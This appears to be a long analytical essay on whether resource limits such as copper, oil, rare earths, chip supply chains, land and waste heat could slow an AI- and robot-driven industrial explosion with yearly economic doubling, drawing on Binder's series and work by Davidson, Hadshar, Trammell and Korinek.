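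The technology needed to offset the shortage differs just as much. In the Cobb-Douglas case, productivity has to rise by about 3.5% a year to sustain yearly doubling, and the improvement can come from anywhere in the economy. With fixed proportions, the amount of the scarce resource used per unit of output has to halve every year, and improvements elsewhere, such as better robots or cheaper steel, don't help.

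In the Cobb-Douglas case, if technology improves more slowly than 3.5% a year, growth slows until it settles at 20 times the rate of technological improvement. An improvement of 1% a year would sustain growth of about 20% a year, a doubling every three and a half years. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automation would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold, because the same technological progress produces much less growth in an economy that needs human workers.

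With a 5% share, the fixed resource lowers the total elasticity from 1 to 0.95, which puts machine production below the threshold for acceleration. Steady technological progress then keeps growth exponential instead of accelerating it. But if machines also do the research, a larger economy makes technology improve faster. Trammell and Korinek's condition for combined automation implies that growth can then still accelerate if *r*, the return to research, exceeds the resource's share. Their *r* for the whole economy is about one third, far above 0.05.

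Much therefore depends on whether σ is close to 1. The steady share of natural resources suggests that it is, because with σ below 1 their share should rise as they become scarcer. But they may not have become scarcer relative to the rest of the economy, because mining companies kept opening new mines and engineers kept finding ways to use less material. If the effective supply grew along with the economy, the share could stay constant whatever the value of σ.

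σ probably also depends on how much time producers have. A factory that runs out of a particular motor this month has to stop, but over five years its engineers could design a robot with another kind. If the economy doubles every year, it goes through five doublings while they do so. An input that is easy to replace at today's growth rates could behave more like the gearbox in an industrial explosion, unless AI makes redesign much faster too.

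### A factory that makes almost all of itself

Engineers who design self-copying machines call the same problem *closure*. A system has full closure if it can supply all the matter, energy and information needed to copy itself. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, closure close to 100% is the most critical requirement for self-replication. The factory must make all its own components and all the tools for making them.

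*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results of a NASA study from the summer of 1980 that included a proposed lunar factory able to copy itself. The factory would have had to rely on what was available on the Moon, so its designers had to consider closure, which people planning a factory on Earth can usually ignore. To prove that closure was complete, they would have needed a list of every part in the factory, down to the screws and washers, and a way to make each one.

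*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites early estimates that 90% to 96% of the mass of such a factory could come from lunar materials. Computer chips weigh very little, so a factory could make 96% of its mass and still depend on Earth for every chip.

Suppose a 100-tonne factory on the Moon can copy itself once a year but needs 4 tonnes of parts from Earth for each copy. If rockets deliver 40 tonnes a year, that is enough for ten new factories a year. The number of factories doubles each year for four years, from 1 to 16. It then rises by only ten a year, even though every factory could make 96% of another one. If shipments grow by 3% a year, the number of factories will eventually grow by 3% a year too.

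Higher closure lets each shipment supply more factories. In this example, raising closure from 96% to 99.6% increases the amount of factory that can be built per tonne of imports from 25 tonnes to 250, so the same rockets could supply 100 new factories a year. But this extends the period of doubling only from four years to seven. Each further tenfold cut in the imports needed per factory would add only three or four doublings.

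The gap matters more when factories copy themselves faster. Between 1978 and 1980, the Space Studies Institute held workshops on lunar factories that could partly replicate themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports their estimates of 15 to 107 tons per factory and a doubling time of 90 days. At that speed, one factory would become a million in just under five years. If each weighed 100 tons and needed 4% of its mass from Earth, the last doubling alone would require about 2 million tons of imports.

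Earth's industries together already make everything they use, but only with human labour. A closure gap here would be any job that robots can't do or any part that they can't make. In Binder's example of such a gap, people still do one task in 20, but workers freed from other tasks can move to it. Surplus steel can't fill a shortage of chips in the same way. A country that built its own robot factories but bought advanced chips abroad would depend on foreign chipmakers as the lunar factory depends on rockets.

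### Would rising prices stop the explosion?

Critics of the industrial explosion use these ideas to argue that Davidson and Hadshar's doubling times are irrelevant. Robots make labour cheap, but a factory also needs energy, raw materials and land. When one input becomes plentiful, the inputs used with it become scarce and expensive. The critics add that labour was already cheap and plentiful in Europe for most of the last thousand years. They also cite Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time.

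Davidson's estimate is based on how quickly capital produces output equal to its own value. He replies that it already covers the cost of resources, because some of that capital could be mining ore instead of assembling robots. This answers the objection that the estimate leaves out the raw materials needed to build factories. But the estimate comes from US manufacturing at today's prices, and the critics argue that those prices would change. It also assumes that mines produce value about as quickly, relative to their cost, as factories do.

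Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up one step when the others stay fixed. It is less of a limit on the machine-production loop because robots can also build more mines, power stations and steelworks. Binder's growth rate includes the capital that all of these require. The law still applies to any step that robots can't expand, as in the gearbox problem.

High prices don't by themselves mean slow growth either, so the critics could be right about prices but wrong about growth. In Trammell and Korinek's model with fixed land, output grows quickly while wages stagnate, and landowners' income rises with output. Growth would stop only if the scarce resource's share of income kept rising, as it does when σ is below 1.

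The critics' more difficult objection is that mines take too long to open. By their figures, a typical mine takes more than ten years to go from exploration to a feasible project, then 1.8 years for construction planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and starting production. Robots can build mines only where there are minerals. The critics say they aren't betting against innovation, but that even existing methods take too long to apply to deposits that weren't worth mining before.

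Davidson answers that the economy can double quickly even if some projects are slow. If a mine takes three years to build, the economy can still double every year as long as builders start enough mines to increase capacity eightfold every three years. He thinks this is affordable because mines make up little of today's capital.

His argument holds for a three-year delay. If builders spend evenly over the three years, the unfinished mines tie up about 2.4 times as much capital as the working ones. Since working mines make up 3% of capital, this adds only about 7% to the economy's capital needs. This also answers much of the critics' worry that soaring interest rates would make mines impossible to finance. Investors would demand a high return for waiting three years, so ore prices would have to rise, but ore would remain a small part of the cost of a robot.

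However, planning ahead can't overcome a delay of more than 14 years, because at one doubling a year, someone looking for ore today would have to plan for an economy about 20,000 times as large. Davidson asks how much of the delay comes from bureaucracy, and how much faster the work would go if robots did it day and night with ten times the budget. Neither he nor the critics have an answer. Miners could at least avoid the search by using known deposits that are currently too poor to mine.

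Davidson also argues, in his Forethought paper with Hadshar, that resource bottlenecks have never capped economic growth, because people have used resources more efficiently, replaced scarce ones and become better at mining. They see no reason for this to change just when robots become more capable than people. They add that the human body is mostly abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so a capable worker doesn't have to contain rare ones. They accept that resources could still be a bottleneck before anyone knows how to build such robots.

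The historical record is a good reason to distrust predictions that one particular material will stop growth, but it covers much slower growth. At 3% a year, an economy takes about 23 years to double, which gives people two decades to find substitutes and open mines. If the economy doubled every year, they would have one year. If substitution mostly takes research and investment, a larger economy with many AI researchers could supply both, and the past pattern might continue at a faster pace. If it mostly takes time, because prospectors have to drill, engineers have to test new materials and factories have to change their equipment, shortages could arrive faster than anyone can solve them.

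## The materials and components that robots and chips depend on

Very few inputs could stop an industrial explosion for good, but several could delay it by years. Copper and oil deposits are limited. Chip factories and the machines inside them take years to build. Dysprosium, a metal that keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, comes mostly from southern China and Myanmar, so export rules can determine who gets it.

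### Metals in the ground

A machine economy would consist largely of steel, and iron is plentiful. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts reserves at 190 billion tonnes of ore, or 76 years of mining at today's rate, and total known resources at more than 800 billion tonnes. The richest ores contain only about twice as much iron as the poorest, so even mining ten times as much would raise the capital needed per tonne by at most 40%. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. Smelting a tonne takes around 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so the supply of aluminium depends mainly on power.

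Copper is more of a problem. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains 0.5% now. People have mined roughly 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the number of machines and buildings would take another 800 million. Binder estimated how poor the ore would become as the economy grew, and how much more machinery it would then take to mine each tonne of metal.

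| Economy compared with today | New copper needed (million tonnes) | Copper content of the poorest ore in use | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 800 | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

Copper reserves are 980 million tonnes, according to the US Geological Survey's 2026 figures, which is enough for one doubling of the economy. An economy five times as large would need more copper than all identified deposits contain. The first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the total in those deposits as 2.1 billion tonnes, but the fourth part gives 1.5 billion. Adding the deposits that geologists expect but haven't found brings the total to 5 or 6 billion tonnes. At today's use of copper per machine, about three doublings would use all of it.

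Costs would probably jump before then. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur either in concentrated ore minerals or as stray atoms in ordinary rock, with little in between. Extracting a metal from ordinary rock would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting it from ore minerals. For copper, the jump comes when the metal makes up around 0.1% of the rock, just below the grade that Binder expects an economy ten times as large to be mining. Binder accepts that his smooth cost estimates probably break down at that point.

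But the limit of three doublings assumes that nobody redesigns wires and motors. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 30% larger, which is inconvenient in a robot's arm but hardly matters in a factory.

As long as ordinary ores last, their falling quality barely slows growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, copper, nickel, lead and zinc need two to three times as much mining capital over the first several doublings, and iron and other ores need about 1.5 times as much. Binder estimates that this would lower the growth rate of 0.788 a year by about 0.02, which adds roughly a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months. His results for each group of metals imply a reduction closer to 0.01.

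### Gold and silver

One critic of Binder's work raised the harder case of gold and silver, calculating that extracting today's output from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

Binder's published results stop at a 20-fold rise in mining capital, which is too small to cover Skinner's jump of 100-fold or more. But they follow the simple formula for capital needs closely enough that the formula can be used to extend them. The table shows how long the economy would take to double if each group of metals became that much harder to mine.

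| Rise in capital needs | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | Iron, gold, silver and other ores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 11.7 months |
| 20 times | 11.1 months | 12.9 months |
| 100 times (extrapolated) | 13 months | 23 months |
| 1,000 times (extrapolated) | 3.2 years | 11 years |

So the critic is right that some metals could hold back growth severely. The right-hand column exaggerates the danger because it includes iron, which occurs in usable ores at every grade and would never have to come from ordinary rock. But the extrapolation also understates the danger, because it includes the extra capital that mines would need but not the extra energy.

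It also assumes that people would keep using as much gold as they do now. Much of the world's gold is in jewellery and vaults, and electronics companies could buy it for years before anyone had to crush ordinary rock. The critic accepts that users would economise as prices rose, but points out that gold is fairly important in electronics. Silver may be harder to save on, because industry uses a larger share of it. Either metal would cap growth only if each new machine needed a fixed amount of it.

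### Oil and its replacements

Oil would run short first. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and producers could recover about 1,500 billion more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that roughly 500 billion barrels went into building the machines, buildings and roads that exist today. An economy four times as large would need three more sets of them, which would take all the recoverable oil. Transport, heating and plastics would also use oil in that time, so Binder concludes that with present methods the remaining oil could support little more than one doubling of the economy.

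Natural gas would last for about three doublings and coal for longer. Companies already turn both into liquid fuel, though on a small scale compared with oil. But burning enough coal to power an industrial explosion would be catastrophic for the climate, so Binder also calculated how fast the economy could grow if it ran entirely on electricity from other sources.

| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
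|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear power at costs projected for 2030 | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with four hours of storage, at costs projected for 2030 | 0.45 | 18 months |

Four hours of storage can't power a factory through the night, so a reliable solar economy would grow more slowly than estimated in the last row. The table also leaves out construction delays. Binder expects that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would, at today's production costs, take closer to two years than one to double.

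Solar power slows growth because today's panels take so long to make up for the resources used to build them. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. This is about a month for today's power stations and 1.6 years for solar power stations, the longest of any industry. An economy that ran on solar power stations couldn't grow faster than about 0.64 a year, the inverse of that payback time, even if everything else took no resources to produce.

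Better panels could remove this limit. Manufacturers now build panels to last 25 years, and most of the material protects them from the weather. If the energy supply doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. Binder sketches a system of very thin panels, storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines that would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. After accounting for factories and supply-chain delays, he finds that energy production could double every ten days to a month.

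Nobody has built such a system. The design uses perovskite tandem solar cells, which manufacturers don't yet make at scale, and Binder allows for decades of engineering progress. He developed the design with help from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. The design is reasonable evidence that physics permits much faster growth, but poor evidence about the first few years after full automation.

Material shortages wouldn't stop the early stages of such a build-out. Replacing the world's current energy supply, about 18 terawatts, would take 16 million tonnes of copper, less than miners produce in a year. At around 100 terawatts, the panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and cells without caesium should be possible. Tin would run short at around 1,000 terawatts. Because the panels have a short life, recyclers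 would have to recover nearly all of these metals every year.

### Magnets, gears and batteries for robots

A robot's body contains much the same materials as a car: steel, aluminium, copper, plastics and electronics. Its motors may be an exception, because the strongest motor magnets contain neodymium, and those that have to work at high temperatures also contain 2% to 4% dysprosium. Both are rare earths, a group of metals that occur together in fixed proportions, so miners can't dig up one without the others.

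A robot with 2 kilograms of high-temperature magnets that are 3% dysprosium would contain 60 grams of dysprosium. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that getting enough dysprosium requires mining 50 to 100 times its mass in mixed rare earths, which comes to 3 to 6 kilograms per robot. Building 20 million such robots, about the number in Binder's fast transition, would therefore require 60,000 to 120,000 tonnes of rare earths. The world produced 390,000 tonnes in 2024, and reserves of more than 90 million tonnes would be enough for at least 15 billion robots.

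There is therefore enough dysprosium in the ground for the first billions of robots. Export controls are the greater risk. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for dysprosium, six other rare earths and magnets that contain them. These licences can determine which countries build robots, even though they don't reduce how much the world can mine. If China withheld them, its own factories would still have magnets, but factories elsewhere might have to wait for new mines and refineries.

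Robots could also use motors without rare-earth magnets. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets, and some motors use no permanent magnets. These motors are heavier for the same power, which matters much more in a humanoid that has to carry its own arms than in a machine bolted to the floor. Most of the robots in an industrial explosion wouldn't need to look human, so a shortage of rare-earth magnets would probably change their design before it limited their number.

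A robot's joints also need gears or screws, which factories cut with precise machine tools. Binder warns that there are too few of these tools for a rapid robot build-out. But he calculates that the machine-tool industry has a payback time of only about a month, so it could catch up quickly once it got the steel, electronics and orders it needed. This is a typical delay, which would slow the first few years and then largely disappear.

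Batteries depend most on lithium. Reserves of 30 million tonnes equal 125 years of mining at today's rate, and known resources are almost four times as large. If lithium use doubled every year, the reserves would last six and a half years and the resources a little over eight. Power grids could use heavier batteries made without lithium, because their storage doesn't have to move, and leave the lithium to robots and vehicles. Binder's solar design, for example, uses iron-air batteries, which get their energy from rusting iron.

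Some batteries also contain nickel and cobalt. Cobalt is almost entirely a by-product of copper and nickel mining, so its supply can't rise unless theirs does. But lithium iron phosphate batteries need neither nickel nor cobalt, and they already have a significant share of the market. Lumps of metal-rich rock on the floor of the Pacific contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, roughly twice the reserves on land. No company had mined them commercially by 2025, mainly because the international regulator hadn't finished its rules.

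### What chip factories need

Silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, and a chip contains very little of anything else. The harder part is building the factories, which takes years, partly because their tools take time to make and install.

The most complex of these tools are extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip using very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. To double production, ASML needs its suppliers of mirrors and lasers to expand, along with the companies that make those suppliers' equipment. Robots that only assemble finished tools in a new factory would save time quickly, but automating the whole chain, down to the machines that make the machines, would take much longer to yield a benefit.

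Other inputs have different weaknesses, as the table shows.

| Input | Use | Scarce in the ground? | What limits supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Printing the finest patterns | No | One seller and a long chain of specialised suppliers |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeding data to AI chips | No | Three main makers, whose factories take years to build |
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for molten silicon | Only in its purest natural form | A few deposits, the best known in North Carolina |
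| Helium | Cooling silicon wafers | Yes | Most comes from natural gas in a few countries |
| Gallium | Power electronics and some special chips | No | A by-product of aluminium refining, mostly in China |
| Transformers and switchgear | Supplying data centres with power | No | Factory capacity |

The supply of a by-product depends on how much of the main product is made. If aluminium production doubled every year, refiners could double their output of gallium too. Helium is a by-product of natural gas production, so an economy that replaced natural gas with solar power would produce less helium just as it needed more. Chipmakers would then have to recycle it or pay to extract it from more difficult sources.

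Iridium, which comes from platinum mining, is a more extreme case. The world produces only 7 or 8 tonnes a year. Electrolysers make hydrogen from water, and one type needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt. A year's supply would be enough for at most 20 gigawatts of that type, though another type needs no iridium.

Existing factories can raise output only so far, whatever buyers are willing to pay. Memory prices rose steeply in late 2025 because AI servers needed more memory than the industry could make. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, buyers wait only weeks for standard machinery but more than a year for some specialised equipment. If cost is any guide, power equipment is a smaller part of the problem than chips, since it makes up about 10% of the capital in an AI data centre and semiconductors make up about half.

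### Would chips hold back yearly doubling?

Critics of Binder's forecast think that chips made with the most advanced methods could be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year. The industry is extremely complex and has long lead times, so even a huge increase in spending might not speed it up enough. Chipmakers might keep up with the first few doublings of the economy but fail at the fourth. The critics add that chips may soon hold back AI more than money or electricity does.

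However, chips are only a small part of what Binder's machine economy has to build. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, data centres have a payback time of about ten days, shorter than that of steelworks or machine-tool makers. An economy could therefore make up for the time chip factories take to build by building far more of them than it needed right away.

These figures come from a model that understates how much capital chip factories need. Binder's tables list hundreds of industries, but the data on how much equipment each one owns cover only about 70 broad groups. The model therefore gives chip factories the same capital per dollar of output as electronics makers in general, although chip factories are unusually expensive. Binder says that robots and chips may be more constraining than energy or raw materials, because their supply chains are much longer.

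Even so, cost alone is unlikely to slow growth much. Suppose chip factories and their suppliers hold 1% of all capital in the model but actually need five times as much. The economy's total capital needs would rise by only 4%, and the doubling time would increase from ten and a half months to about eleven. The critics have a stronger argument about time and expertise, which money may not buy.

A long lead time by itself delays growth but doesn't permanently slow it. Suppose new chip factories take three years to arrive. For the first three years after full automation, chip output grows by 25% a year as factories ordered earlier come online. After that, output doubles every year. The next table compares this with an industry whose output could double every year from the start.

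| Years after full automation | Chip output without the delay | Chip output with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 |
| 7 | 128 | 31 |

With the delay, output always stays about two years behind, but it eventually grows just as fast. The slowdown would be permanent only if the capacity of some step could not be expanded. If only a few hundred people could polish the mirrors for lithography machines, and neither AI nor other people could learn the skill, the number of machines would rise by a fixed amount each year, as the number of robots did when they depended on handmade gearboxes. Nobody has shown that chipmaking contains such a step, or that AI could quickly take over every step, some of which rely on expertise that has never been written down.

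Companies could also get around a shortage of lithography machines by making more chips with older methods. These chips do less work for the same money and electricity. Even if they were ten times worse in both respects, the economy could double every year and a half under emergency use, according to Binder's case in which robots and computing both cost ten times as much. Their electricity use wouldn't be prohibitive. A current server uses about 12 kilowatts and replaces around 130 workers, or about 90 watts per worker. The older chips would need ten times that, or 0.9 kilowatts, which is about as much as a robot needs to move.

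The number of chips the robots would need depends mainly on how efficient AI becomes. If each robot needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the central estimate for matching a human brain, then 20 million robots working around the clock would need twice the capacity of the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026. If each needs 100 times as much, which is still within the estimate's range, they would need about 200 times the early 2026 capacity. At the recent pace of one doubling every ten months, chipmakers would take more than six years to supply that.

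The chip shortage that critics expect is plausible for the first few years, especially if AI needs much more computing than the central estimate. The evidence for a lasting limit is weak. Delays would matter more for AI research than for robots, because robots can do useful work with slower chips, while the software and investment loops depend directly on how much computing developers can get.

### Heat, sunlight and land

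Energy use can't keep doubling on Earth for long, even with perfect machines and unlimited metals. People now use about 18 terawatts. If each unit of output keeps needing the same energy, the number of doublings before the economy reaches a limit of *P* terawatts is

doublings = log<sub>2</sub>(*P*/18)

The table applies this to four limits, which the paragraphs below explain.

| Limit | Power in terawatts (*P*) | Multiple of today's use | Doublings |
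|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 0.7 °C | 1,400 | 78 | 6.3 |
| Solar panels cover all land | 6,000 | 333 | 8.4 |
| 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 10,000 | 556 | 9.1 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 200,000 | 11,000 | 13.4 |

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Forethought points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable if people produced significantly more energy than it receives from the sun, but the heat would cause problems much earlier. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 140,000 terawatts, and radiates the same amount back into space. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so adding 1%, or 1,400 terawatts, would raise the temperature by a quarter of a per cent. The average surface temperature is about 288 degrees above absolute zero, so this is a rise of roughly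 0.7 °C, before any further warming from melting ice or extra water vapour. Adding as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun would warm it by more than 50 °C.

This limit applies to nuclear power, fossil fuels and energy beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover. Land limits their output instead. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that panels covering all land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. They would also need 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, about as much as geologists think the Earth's deposits contain. Capturing the 5% of sunlight used in Forethought's estimate of the largest possible robot population would require covering parts of the ocean as well.

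People would presumably refuse to cover all their farms, forests and cities, so the practical limit is lower. If they gave up a tenth of the land, the economy could double five times instead of more than eight. Each halving of the energy needed per unit of output would allow one more doubling. But the best plants already make iron and aluminium with within a factor of about two of the minimum energy physically required, so efficiency gains in basic materials would allow at most about one extra doubling.

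If the economy doubled every year, it would reach the waste-heat limit in a little over six years. Chip production could grow for longer, partly because chips now use only a small share of the world's energy. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could rise about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth, or between 16 and 17 doublings. Capturing all the energy the sun emits would allow another billionfold increase, or 30 doublings, if anyone could build the equipment in space.
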